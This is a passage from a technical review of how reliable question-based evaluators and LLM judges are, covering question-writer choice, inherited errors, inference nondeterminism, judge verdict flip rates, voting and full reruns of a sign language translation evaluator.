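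Fabbri and colleagues came to a different conclusion about the question generator. They started from the best version of their metric, QAFactEval, and replaced one component at a time. They measured each version's balanced accuracy at telling consistent summaries from inconsistent ones. The best version scored 77.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

| Component replaced | Alternatives tried | Accuracy with the alternatives |
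|---|---|---|
| Question writer | 4 | 67.0–75.1% |
| Answerer | 4 | 75.7–77.4% |
| Choice of phrases to ask about | 3 | 66.4–75.7% |
| Method of comparing answers | 5 | 68.4–77.3% |
| Treatment of unanswerable questions | 3 | 67.4–73.8% |

The best question writer wrote long, clumsy questions that averaged about 17 tokens, compared with 10 for the other writers, and copied most of their words from the summary. In one summary from the paper, the football pundit Paul Merson was unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. A more fluent writer asked "What is Paul Merson not happy with?", and the answerer took "he shouldn't have been in the squad" from the article, which scored only 0.30 for match. The best writer asked "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", and the answerer replied "Townsend's call-up", a perfect match.

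The choice of phrases to ask about mattered as much as the choice of writer. Accuracy was lowest, at 66.4%, when the questions were only about named entities, such as people and places. The summaries contained three named entities on average, while the other methods each found more than ten phrases, so asking only about named entities also reduced the number of questions.

The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. In both, changing the answerer made little difference, and a worse question writer did some harm, at least on CNN/Daily Mail. Wang and colleagues called QAGS robust because even their weakest writer gave a correlation of 0.48, well above the 0.30 of the best word-overlap metric. Fabbri and colleagues wanted to know which components were worth improving, so a loss of that size mattered to them. They also compared a wider range of writers. The writers in Wang and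 colleagues' main comparison differed in how well they predicted the same kind of news question, while Fabbri and colleagues' writers were trained on different datasets and produced questions that differed in length and style.

Neither study shows that the choice of answerer is unimportant. Fabbri and colleagues used the same model throughout to decide whether a question had an answer in the source, so their comparison of answerers covers only the questions that this model judged answerable. When they stopped giving unanswerable questions a score of zero, accuracy fell to 72.1%. Manakul and colleagues found a much larger effect when they switched to an answerer that can process only 512 tokens at a time. The correlation on the podcast transcripts, which average nearly 6,000 words, fell from 0.77 to 0.35.

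A larger or more general question writer is not always better. When Manakul and colleagues replaced their question writer with a smaller version of the same model, the correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.29 on XSum but fell from 0.77 to 0.65 on podcasts. They also prompted GPT-3, without any special training, to write 50 questions per summary. It reached correlations of 0.39 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.13 on XSum, compared with 0.46 and 0.31 for the weaker of their two trained writers. GPT-3 wrote all 50 questions for only about a quarter of the summaries and stopped at 20 for the rest, so this experiment changed the number of questions as well as the writer. Going from 50 questions to 20 lowered the trained writer's correlation on XSum by about 0.08, which would explain less than half of the gap on that dataset.

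*SESSE* reports a cleaner comparison with newer models. Qwen2-VL-7B judged pairs of responses using either its own questions or questions written by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its best accuracy was 66.3% with each question set. The two sets were not necessarily interchangeable, because the judge may have got different pairs right with each, and accuracy may have differed at other settings.

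### Valid questions and varied questions

*YourBench* (2025) presents a program that turns documents into test questions, and compares the questions that 26 models wrote from the same documents with the same settings. Twenty trained annotators checked a sample of 2,000 questions, with three annotators per question. They judged about 85% of the questions valid, meaning that the question was clear, made sense, and could be answered from the document alone.

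The paper also measures diversity, or how widely a model's questions range across topics. A separate program converts each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The diversity score combines the average distance between questions with how evenly they spread across groups of similar questions.

| Question writer | Validity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| o3 mini | 0.96 | 0.26 |
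| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.81 | 0.93 |

o3 mini scored highest for validity but had the least varied questions, while Qwen2.5 32B had the most varied questions but scored well below the top for validity. DeepSeek V3 did well on both, so the trade-off is avoidable. With about 77 sampled questions per model, each validity figure has a margin of error of roughly seven points either way. The validity gap between o3 mini and Qwen2.5 32B is probably real, but the order of the models in between is uncertain.

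A laboratory that chooses a question writer solely for the validity of its questions could end up with valid questions that cover only a small part of the text.

Letting one of the tested systems write the questions can also bias a comparison. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, had models write texts for translation and then grade the translations. Each model ranked itself first, contrary to the consensus of the other models. Writing the test and grading it each contributed to the bias, and together they produced a larger one. More varied source texts reduced the bias but did not remove it. *Silencer* (2025) likewise reports that models generally do better on tests they wrote themselves, with an average advantage of 0.103 on one task and 0.058 on another. A model that must take its questions from a human reference has less room to favour itself, but using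 a model that isn't being tested would still be safer.

### Questions written by people

If poor questions limit these evaluators, questions written by people should improve them. In *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022) tested this on error localization, the task of finding which phrases in a summary are wrong. They first evaluated two automatic metrics, QAFactEval and the older QuestEval. Both were competitive with other methods at judging whole summaries, though not on every dataset. Both were worse at finding the errors than a simple program that flagged any noun, number, adjective or pronoun missing from the source.

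The main cause was that errors in one part of the summary got into questions about other parts. In one example, a summary mentions someone who has collected matchbox labels for 15 years. The article confirms the matchbox labels but does not mention 15 years. To check "matchbox labels", the metric generates the question "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" A careful answerer finds no answer to this in the article, so the metric marks the correct phrase as false.

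Kamoi and colleagues call these inherited errors. In one set of faulty XSum summaries, 93% of QAFactEval's questions contained information that the article did not support. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries, QAFactEval correctly accepted 93% of true phrases when the question had no inherited error, but only 65% when it had one.

Shorter questions repeat fewer of the summary's errors, but they can be too vague. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that names only Cambridgeshire. The article also mentions rain in Norfolk and Lincolnshire, so the answerer may reasonably name those instead, and the metric then marks Cambridgeshire as false.

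To see whether better questions would solve the problem, researchers had annotators write 2,186 questions about phrases in 150 summaries. For each phrase, the annotators wrote the shortest question that was still clear, the longest reasonable one, and some in between. The researchers put these questions into QAFactEval and left the rest of the metric unchanged. The metric found errors no better with questions of any of the three lengths than with the automatic questions. The researchers used half of the summaries to set the metric's thresholds, which left about 75 for the test, so they could have missed a small improvement.

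The researchers then chose, for each phrase, the human question that gave the best result. This improved error localization significantly, so suitable questions existed. But the researchers could pick them only because they already knew which phrases were false, which is what the metric is supposed to detect.

A stronger question writer would have the same problem, since it would still have no way to identify which parts of the summary to leave out of its questions. A stronger answerer could make the problem worse, because it would more reliably refuse questions with a false premise. Kamoi and colleagues therefore conclude that better models alone cannot repair this kind of metric, and recommend methods that check directly whether the source supports a statement. Their argument holds as long as the answerer must either give an answer or declare the question unanswerable. A current model could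 reply that the answer is matchbox labels but that the article does not mention 15 years, and an evaluator designed to use such replies might avoid much of the problem.

Scores for whole summaries are affected much less. A question can inherit an error only if the summary contains one, so the extra failures lower scores that should be low anyway. This helps explain why long questions worked so well for Fabbri and colleagues even though they inherit more errors. A laboratory can therefore have good reason to trust such a metric's overall score even when its list of errors is unreliable.

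Evaluators that generate their questions from a human reference avoid inherited errors because they don't use the candidate to write the questions. One mistake can still make several questions fail, as swapping the two rivers did in the Tabaci example, so a failed question does not always show where the mistake is.

### A human check of one question bank

For Ranum and colleagues, a judge checked 200 questions, 50 from each of four datasets, and found 96% of them usable (95% interval, 92% to 98%). A usable question was well formed, could be answered from the reference, and assumed nothing that the reference did not state. The judge also considered 96% of the wrong options sound.

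The earlier steps also did well. All 400 content units that the judge checked appeared in the reference, although 5% were unnecessary. The units left out only 0.9% of the reference's content words, so these steps lost few facts before the model began writing questions.

Without the reference, the judge succeeded 15% of the time (interval 11% to 21%), and the interval includes the rate for blind guessing. The world-knowledge probe therefore seems to have removed most questions that people could answer from general knowledge.

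The answering step was less accurate on machine translations than on the reference. When the judge and the model both read the reference, they agreed on all 50 questions. On machine translations they agreed on 92%, with an interval of 81% to 97%. Ranum and colleagues classify all four disagreements as cases where the model was too generous. Three of the four earned credit, which raised the score on these questions by six points. With so few questions, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 16 points.

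An error of six points would matter for measuring how much content a translation preserves. It would matter less for ranking systems if the model overestimated every system's score by the same amount, but 50 questions are too few to check this. All these figures also depend on one person's judgement, so we can't tell how often two judges would disagree. A second judge might have accepted some of the vague translations that the first rejected.

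### Stable correlations and changing scores

Scores can change even when their correlation with human ratings does not. If a harder set of questions lowered every summary's score by ten points, the correlation would stay the same. It can also stay the same when individual scores move in different directions. Suppose the scores from two question banks each have a correlation of 0.55 with human ratings. If the two sets of scores are related only through those ratings, their correlation with each other is 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. Many summaries would then score well with one bank and poorly with the other. The QAGS results for different question writers don't rule this out, because they show only how well the scores from each writer's questions correlate with human ratings.

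*YourBench* gives clearer evidence because it directly compares results from two sets of questions. The program used Wikipedia pages to write new versions of seven subjects from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions, and eight models answered both the old and new questions. Across the 56 combinations of model and subject, the old and new scores correlated at only 0.38. The new questions were harder overall, so some of this disagreement may have come from whole subjects becoming harder. When the researchers averaged each model's scores, the correlation rose to 0.96 and the models ranked in the same order, although the paper reports only seven averages for its eight models. Either set could therefore be used to choose the best model overall, but the two could give quite different results for a particular model in a single subject, such as anatomy.

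## Repeated answering and judging of the same questions

Researchers can also keep the questions fixed and repeat only the answering or grading step, so any change in the result must come from that step. Most such studies test models that answer exam questions or judge chatbots' responses, not complete evaluators that generate their own questions. But the answering and grading steps in these evaluators are much the same as the tasks in those studies, so their results should vary for the same reasons.

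### Why identical inputs give different outputs

Sampling makes answers differ at any temperature above zero. Greedy decoding removes the sampling, but rounded totals still depend on the order of addition.

Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. Working from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds this to 1,230, adds the other 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 8, then adds this to 1,230 to get 1,238, which rounds to 1,240.

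According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the rounding in a language model's answer depends on batch size, which varies with how busy the server is. The user can neither see nor control this. The software splits up additions differently for different batch sizes, so multiplying one matrix row alone gives different numbers than multiplying it together with 2,047 others. Multiplying the same two full matrices 1,000 times on a graphics card gives exactly the same numbers every time. The variation therefore does not come from the chip's many cores finishing their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, which is a popular explanation.

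In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. On another setup, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

A company can also change the model behind a name without telling its users. The answers can then change even at temperature zero, because the new model may give a different token the highest probability. Repeats run in one afternoon would probably not reveal such a change. Even if the model stays the same, a new graphics card or software version can change the rounding in its calculations.

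### Tests of supposedly deterministic settings

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic measurement of how much accuracy varies between repeated runs in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*. They ran five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B, ten times on each of eight multiple-choice tasks, with a temperature of zero and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, the best and worst runs differed by 5 to 15 points in accuracy.

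The researchers also counted the questions on which all ten runs agreed. In a task about humorous changes to film and band names, GPT-4o chose the same option every time for 95% of the questions, though it never produced the same text in all ten runs. On college mathematics, it chose the same option every time for only half of the questions. Across tasks, answers were less stable when the outputs were longer.

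The paper also reports a gap of 72 points for one model on college mathematics. This is the gap between a hypothetical best run, which gets a question right if any real run did, and a hypothetical worst run, which gets a question wrong if any real run did. The scores of real runs were much closer together.

When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimizations, the outputs were identical. This suggests that much of the variation came from how commercial servers handle requests, although they could not inspect those servers.

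Yuan and colleagues tested 12 setups, combining two types of graphics card, two numbers of cards and three batch sizes. With the common 16-bit number format BF16 and greedy decoding, the accuracy of one small reasoning model across these setups had a standard deviation of 9.15 points on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. Test size alone would make the first figure about four times the second, since an average over 30 problems varies more than one over 500. The rest of the gap may be due to AIME's harder problems, which need longer answers. With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviation fell to zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500.

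### What reproducible output costs

A server can avoid the problem by always adding numbers in the same order, however many requests it is processing. *CoRun* (2026) calls a calculation batch-invariant if a request's output doesn't depend on the other requests in the batch or on its position among them. In a Thinking Machines Lab test, summarized in lecture slides from UNC Charlotte, 1,000 runs of one prompt at a temperature of zero produced 80 different outputs with ordinary software but only one with batch-invariant software.

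The fixed order is slower because the server can no longer use the fastest method for its current load. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a slowdown of 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's version and an average of 34% for its own. The slower method can also affect other requests on the same server. In a test reported in *LLM-42* (2026), only one of 11 requests needed a reproducible answer, but all 11 had to use the slower method, and the server's total output fell by 56%.

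By November 2026, researchers had found methods that slowed responses much less. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the shape of the batch constant, which adds 5% to 7% to the response time, whereas the batch-invariant mode of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, more than doubles it. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps most of the fast methods but holds constant the choices that would otherwise depend on the load. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as an ordinary server, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing modes.

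A laboratory that runs its own model can therefore remove this source of variation with little effort. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* documents a setting for this on many Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. Laboratories that use a company's online service can't change how its servers do the arithmetic. Even Xin and colleagues' system guarantees identical output only for the same model, hardware and settings, so a second laboratory with different graphics cards might still get a different score.

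Identical output also doesn't make a verdict trustworthy. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty point out that a fixed seed only repeats one draw from the model's distribution. If a judge would prefer response A in 55% of random draws, fixing the seed gives the same winner every time, and the repeated results don't show how close the decision was.

### How often judges change their verdicts

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three freely downloadable judges three times each, with the same prompts and settings. The judges decided which of two chatbots did better, or declared a tie, on 761 conversations from MT-Bench. They also decided whether each summary in the SummaC collection agreed with its source. The researchers measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. The accuracies in the table compare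 the SummaC verdicts with human labels, and guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Alpha, MT-Bench | Alpha, SummaC | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.51 | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Researchers commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8, but no judge reached that on either task. Even Qwen3, the most consistent of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61% of the MT-Bench conversations.

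Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning sampling off makes the judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, and the standard deviation of a single run's accuracy was 0.3 to 2.1 points, depending on the judge, so chance could explain the losses.

Many more repeats, on far fewer questions, come from Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same pair of responses to each of 29 questions 50 times, at a temperature of 1. The flip rate is the share of trials that did not give the most common verdict:

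$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{50}$$

The flip rate averaged 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were only 4% and 6%, because a minority of questions caused most of the flips. The highest flip rate was 56%, on a reasoning question where the most common verdict occurred in only 44% of the trials. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie is a third outcome.

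Two single runs disagree more often than the flip rate, because either run could give the less common verdict. On a question with two possible verdicts and a flip rate of 14%, they disagree 24% of the time.

Two features of the design probably raised the flip rates. Yagubyan chose pairs of good responses that were hard to rank, with average ratings of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. The order of the responses also varied randomly between trials, so a judge that favoured whichever came first would change its verdict even without any randomness of its own. At a temperature of zero, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%.

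*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) compares 39 models on tasks for the German public sector. To test the benchmark's judge, Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade 200 outputs per task ten times, at a temperature of zero and with a fixed seed. The 95% intervals for the average scores were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best and worst of the 39 models are 0.21 to 0.34 apart, depending on the task, so neighbouring models are on average only 0.006 to 0.009 apart. Dalerci and colleagues therefore recommend treating the ranking as broad tiers.

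These studies used small or older models. Qwen3 did better than the older Llama 3.1 in Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, and the strongest judges of late 2026 may be even more consistent.

### Single verdicts and averages

An earlier study seems to contradict these results. In *Accurate and Nuanced Open-QA Evaluation Through Textual Entailment*, Yao and Barbosa (2024) used GPT-3.5 to judge whether answers to factual questions were right. The model first turns the question and answer into a statement, then checks whether this statement implies the reference answer or follows from it. For example, if the reference says that the body absorbs iron best in the duodenum, the answer "in the small intestine" still counts as right, though it is less specific.

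Yao and Barbosa repeated this process with four seeds on 2,000 answers from each of two question sets, at a temperature of zero. The wording of about one statement in seven changed, but agreement between runs on the implication test was high, with a Cohen's kappa (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.87 to 0.92. The evaluator's overall accuracy, measured against human verdicts, varied by only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

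Much of the contrast comes from comparing single verdicts with averages. Yao and Barbosa's figures imply that about 4% of the answers to the first question set, or 80 in 2,000, changed category between two runs. If each change is equally likely to raise or lower the score, most changes cancel out, and the typical difference is $\sqrt{80}$, or about nine answers. That is less than half a percentage point, which is consistent with the published result.

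Xin and colleagues found the same pattern when they gave Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. In *MÖVE*, the grade for a single output typically varied by about 0.05 between repeats. Averaging 200 independent grades divides that variation by about 14, which would give an interval about 0.014 wide. This is in the middle of the range that Dalerci and colleagues report.

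In a 100-question comparison, the judge's randomness alone would rarely reverse the ranking of two models ten points apart, but it often could if they were two or three points apart. If every outcome is a win or a loss and the flip rates average 14%, the number of wins has a standard deviation of at most 3.5. Yagubyan warns that a rerun would change about 14 outcomes and could therefore reverse the ranking of models up to ten points apart, which overstates the effect on the total.

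### Narrow questions and broad ratings

Consistency also depends on the kind of judgement. Haldar and Hockenmaier's three judges were all more consistent when checking a summary against its source than when choosing the better of two conversations. Yagubyan's judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge questions, but 39% and 22% on coding, where two good programs can differ in many ways. In *MÖVE*, three different judges agreed more on the factual correctness of short answers (alpha 0.68) than of summaries (alpha 0.55).

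None of these comparisons isolates the effect of question breadth, because the tasks also differ in difficulty and in how close the competing responses are, and the studies used different models and temperatures. A narrow question doesn't guarantee a stable answer, as GPT-4o's results on college mathematics show. Stability probably requires both a clear criterion and an answer that can be reached in few steps.

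A question about which country a river is in, with the text provided and six options, meets both conditions. Scores can vary more when a grader marks free-text answers from 0 to 10, as in *SurveyBench*. Yagubyan's judges also rated each response on its own from 1 to 10, and their ratings for the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points. A single rating therefore had a margin of error of ±1.2 points, while the two responses to a question differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points on average.

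### Voting and averaging

The usual remedy is to repeat the judgement and take the most common verdict. If a judge gives its usual verdict with probability $p$ and there are only two possible verdicts, the majority of three runs gives that verdict with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If each run independently gives a question's usual verdict with probability $p = 0.86$, the majority of three runs gives it with probability 0.95, which removes almost two thirds of the flips. Voting helped much less in Yagubyan's data because the flips were concentrated in a few questions. A single trial matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6% of the time, and a vote of three matched it about 90% of the time.

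| Questions | Trials needed to match 90% of the time | Trials needed to match 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates below 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

Questions on which the judge almost always gives the same verdict hardly need a majority vote, and a small vote helps little when the judge is almost evenly split. For example, if a judge prefers one response 55% of the time, a majority vote of 11 judgments finds that preference only 63% of the time. Yagubyan found diminishing returns beyond about 20 trials and suggests running 5 to 10 on every question, with more only for the close ones. When the judge is almost evenly split, reporting a near tie would take fewer trials and be more informative.

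Voting can also improve accuracy a little. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's test, a vote of three raised agreement with the human labels by 1.2 to 2.5 points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, the vote was more accurate than the best single run.

For numerical ratings, the equivalent is averaging. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of ratings, so averaging 16 ratings would reduce Yagubyan's margin of 1.2 points to 0.3. That is still about as large as the typical difference between the responses, and halving it to 0.15 would take 64 ratings.

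An average also keeps information that a vote discards. If the answerer gets a question right in 26 of 50 trials, a vote counts it as fully right, the same as 50 out of 50, while an average gives it 0.52. When an evaluator adds up scores from hundreds of questions, averaging therefore gives a better estimate of a typical run's score.

### Errors that repetition leaves in place

A majority vote over repeated trials gives the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. Yagubyan ran each of two judges 50 times per question, but their majority verdicts agreed on only 22 of the 29 questions. The prompt's wording could also matter. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases, though some of these changes may have been due to chance because each majority came from just 20 trials.

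Dalerci and colleagues found that scores for the same output varied two to four times as much between judges as between repeats by one judge. On faithfulness, which is whether an answer stays within its source, Mistral-Large-3 gave an average score of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini gave 0.823. GPT-4o mini was the strictest of three judges on 90% of the outputs, because it rejected answers that the source implied but did not state. Running both judges many times would measure this gap of 0.075 precisely, but it would not show which judge was right.

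Combining different judges helps if their errors differ. If one is too strict and another too lenient, their average may be closer to the truth. Combining them doesn't remove an error they share. Ranum and colleagues' answerer accepted vague translations that a person rejected. If other models are equally lenient, a panel of them would accept the same translations. Only a comparison with careful human answers can reveal such an error.

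Repeated answering also misses all the variation that comes from writing new questions. In the Tabaci example, a perfectly consistent answerer would give the candidate with the wrong country the same score in every repeat, so the standard deviation would be zero. But that score depends on how many of the questions happen to be about the country, and a laboratory can detect this effect only by generating the questions again.

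## Full reruns that generate the questions again

A full rerun repeats the whole evaluation on the same texts, including writing the questions, so its results reflect random variation from every step of the evaluator. In the most detailed published example, Ranum and colleagues ran their sign language evaluator this way ten times on each of two test sets.

### Ten reruns of one pipeline

Each rerun reused the saved translations from the six translation systems. The evaluator extracted content units from the references, wrote and filtered a new set of questions, and answered them.

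The size of the question bank hardly changed across reruns, ranging from 5,803 to 5,906 questions on Phoenix-2014T (German weather forecasts) and from 7,893 to 8,037 on CSL-Daily (everyday Chinese phrases). But only 71.7% of the questions in one Phoenix-2014T bank also appeared in another, and only 77.9% on CSL-Daily.

The scores changed very little across the ten runs. Each system's score had a standard deviation of 0.17 to 0.34 points on Phoenix-2014T and 0.11 to 0.26 points on CSL-Daily. A system called CiCo had the widest range, from 56.04% to 57.03% on Phoenix-2014T. On each test set, the six systems ranked in the same order in every run.

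### Where the runs diverged

To find the source of the variation, the researchers compared pairs of runs one model call at a time and counted how often the same input produced identical text.

| Step | Identical replies, Phoenix-2014T | Identical replies, CSL-Daily |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting content units | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Writing questions | 57.6% | 62.8% |
| Writing distractors | 98.0% | 98.3% |
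| Answering | 99.96% | 99.96% |

Nearly all the variation comes from the question-writing step, the only one of these steps that routinely samples at a temperature above zero. The small differences in the other steps come from the server's arithmetic. Extraction changed for two or three of the 641 weather forecasts. At the answering step, an agreement rate of 99.96% means that about two answers in a bank of 5,863 would change, which could move a score by at most 0.04 points.

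These percentages cover only inputs that occurred in both runs. A question that appears in only one bank has no matching call at the answering step, so the 99.96% measures how stable the answers are when the question stays the same. There is no published figure for the gates.

Question writing combines a greedy pass with a sampled one. If the two passes make equal numbers of calls and the greedy calls nearly always repeat, then roughly one in six sampled calls on Phoenix-2014T and one in four on CSL-Daily must also have returned the same reply. This is more repetition than the paper's remark that the sampled pass "essentially never repeats" suggests. The sampled calls may repeat because short sentences allow few natural questions. The question banks overlap more than the replies do because each reply contains two to four questions, and two replies that differ in one question can still share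 the others.

### Why the scores barely moved

Since the recurring questions get almost exactly the same answers, only replacing the others can change a score much. If the replacements were independent of the questions they replaced, a score of 55% on Phoenix-2014T would have a standard deviation of about 0.35 points. The observed standard deviations for that test set are all lower, from 0.17 to 0.34 points.

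They are probably lower because the new questions ask about the same facts. The content units are almost identical from run to run, and the questions in each bank mention about 89% of the references' content words on Phoenix-2014T and 95% on CSL-Daily. In the Tabaci example, one run might generate "Of which river is the Tabaci River a tributary?" and the next "Which river is the Tabaci River a tributary of?" A translation that fails one of these questions will almost certainly fail the other.

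Averaging over hundreds of texts also hides variation in the individual scores. The paper does not report how much the score of a single translation changed, but the system scores allow a rough estimate. If the texts' scores vary independently, the typical standard deviation for one text is the system's standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of texts. On both test sets this comes to about 4 to 9 points. One question about a weather forecast is worth about 11 points, so some translations' scores would not change and others would rise or fall by the value of one or two questions.

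### Question luck and text luck on one scale

Ranum and colleagues report that the uncertainty from the choice of test sentences is "between seven and sixteen times" larger than the variation between banks. This overstates the difference, because they measure the variation between banks by one standard deviation but the uncertainty by half the width of a 95% interval, which is about two standard errors. They note the mismatch in an appendix and give a corrected ratio of three to nine.

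The table below puts both on the same scale, in percentage points. The text error is the published half-width divided by 1.96.

| System | Phoenix-2014T score | Bank error | Text error | CSL-Daily score | Bank error | Text error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2RL | 53.05 | 0.32 | 1.35 | 11.55 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| CiCo | 56.47 | 0.34 | 1.31 | 26.89 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| Fla-LLM | 55.23 | 0.17 | 1.29 | 40.95 | 0.21 | 1.04 |
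| GFSLT | 53.93 | 0.24 | 1.28 | 22.19 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| SignCL | 54.28 | 0.17 | 1.33 | 21.09 | 0.17 | 0.87 |
| SingleStream | 65.85 | 0.27 | 1.22 | 61.42 | 0.26 | 1.03 |

The correction doesn't change the paper's main conclusion. Because the squares of independent errors add, including the bank error widens the interval by only about 3%, even where that error is largest relative to the text error. A laboratory that wants to know how a system will do on new sentences should fund more test sentences before more reruns.

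Ten runs are too few to compare the bank errors reliably. CiCo's score appears to vary twice as much as SignCL's on Phoenix-2014T, but chance alone could easily produce a twofold gap between the largest and smallest of six estimates.

### The closest pair

SignCL and GFSLT are only 0.35 points apart on Phoenix-2014T, but SignCL scored higher in all ten reruns. The paper's advice to ignore gaps below about half a point can be consistent with this result because it applies to a single run. It also matters whether the two systems answered the same questions.

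In each rerun, both systems answered the same question bank, so some of the error from the choice of questions affected both scores equally and canceled out in the comparison. If one laboratory scored SignCL and another scored GFSLT, each with its own bank, that error would no longer cancel. Given the bank errors in the table, GFSLT would then score higher about 12% of the time. Even with a shared bank, the order could occasionally reverse, although it was the same in all ten results. If the true reversal rate were one in four, ten results without a reversal would still occur about 6% of the time.

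Half a point is a lenient threshold when scores come from separate question banks. On Phoenix-2014T, the 95% margin for the difference between two systems ranges from about 0.5 points for the steadiest pair to 0.9 points for C2RL and CiCo.

Averaging the ten runs reduces the bank error in the gap between SignCL and GFSLT to about 0.1 points, so SignCL very probably scores higher on these 641 forecasts with this evaluator. But a different set of forecasts could easily change the gap by more than a point, so the ten reruns don't show that SignCL is the better translator.

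### Inconsistent figures in the paper

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the number of questions per reference. Its table of bank sizes lists averages of 9.15 for Phoenix-2014T and 6.78 for CSL-Daily, which match the total number of questions divided by the number of references. The appendix on confidence intervals cites the same table but gives 5.2 to 6.4, which may be left over from an earlier version of the pipeline. The published intervals don't depend on the lower figures, because the bootstrap resamples whole texts.

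The main results also differ slightly from the reruns. On Phoenix-2014T, all six published scores are 0.2 to 0.5 points below the ten-run averages, and SignCL's published score of 53.8% is lower than any of its ten rerun scores. On CSL-Daily, GFSLT's published score of 22.7% is about 0.4 points higher than any of its ten rerun scores.

An appendix lists a Phoenix-2014T bank of 5,934 questions, more than any of the reruns produced, and the main results may come from that bank. The appendix calls its banks "uncapped", which suggests a different limit on the number of questions. The paper's two ways of combining sentence scores could also explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, small differences in set-up can change a score by more than the reruns suggest, even within one research group.

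### What stayed the same in every rerun

The same model performed every step in all ten reruns, with the same prompts. If this model accepts vague translations too readily, it does so in every rerun, so the standard deviation doesn't reflect that error.

A different question writer could change the scores much more. *InfiniteScienceGym* (Bentham and Srikumar, 2026) tested models on 500 questions about simulated research data. A program wrote the questions from templates, and then three language models each reworded them.

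| Model tested | Template wording | Reworded by GPT-OSS 20B | Reworded by Gemma 3 27B | Reworded by Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.2% | 48.0% | 39.1% | 43.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43.7% | 41.9% | 27.8% | 28.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 29.7% | 30.0% | 26.9% | 29.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 led GPT-OSS 20B by 14 points with the original wording and trailed it by one point with Qwen3 4B's wording. Some of the rewording was faulty. In a published example, the acidity had to be exactly 4.0, 5.0 or 6.0, but Gemma 3's version allowed anything between 4.0 and 6.0. The gates in a question-generating evaluator might catch some such errors. Still, ten reruns with one writer can't show how much the scores depend on that writer.

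The texts were also very short. A Phoenix-2014T reference has about 12 words, so nine questions can cover nearly everything in it. An evaluator that asks ten questions about a fifty-page report must omit most of the facts, and two runs may ask about quite different ones. The scores of long texts could therefore vary much more between runs than these results suggest.

### Reruns served from a cache

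Ranum and colleagues' program caches model replies, so an interrupted run can resume without repeating finished calls. It labels each reply with the model, prompt, input, temperature and a few other settings.

The label does not include a run number, so if someone restarts the program with the cache in place, even the sampled pass returns its old questions. The standard deviation is then exactly zero because the program reread saved files, so such a rerun does not test the evaluator's stability.

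The ten published reruns must have generated their questions again, because cached calls would have produced identical questions every time instead of 58% to 63% of the time. They must also have generated the answers again, or agreement between the answers would have been 100%.

A partly filled cache is harder to notice. If a laboratory deletes the stored questions but keeps the extracted content units, the question banks differ between runs and the scores vary, but the scores don't reflect any variation from extraction. Adding a run number to each label would prevent both problems and still let an interrupted run resume.

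### New questions from a program, and repeats on old ones

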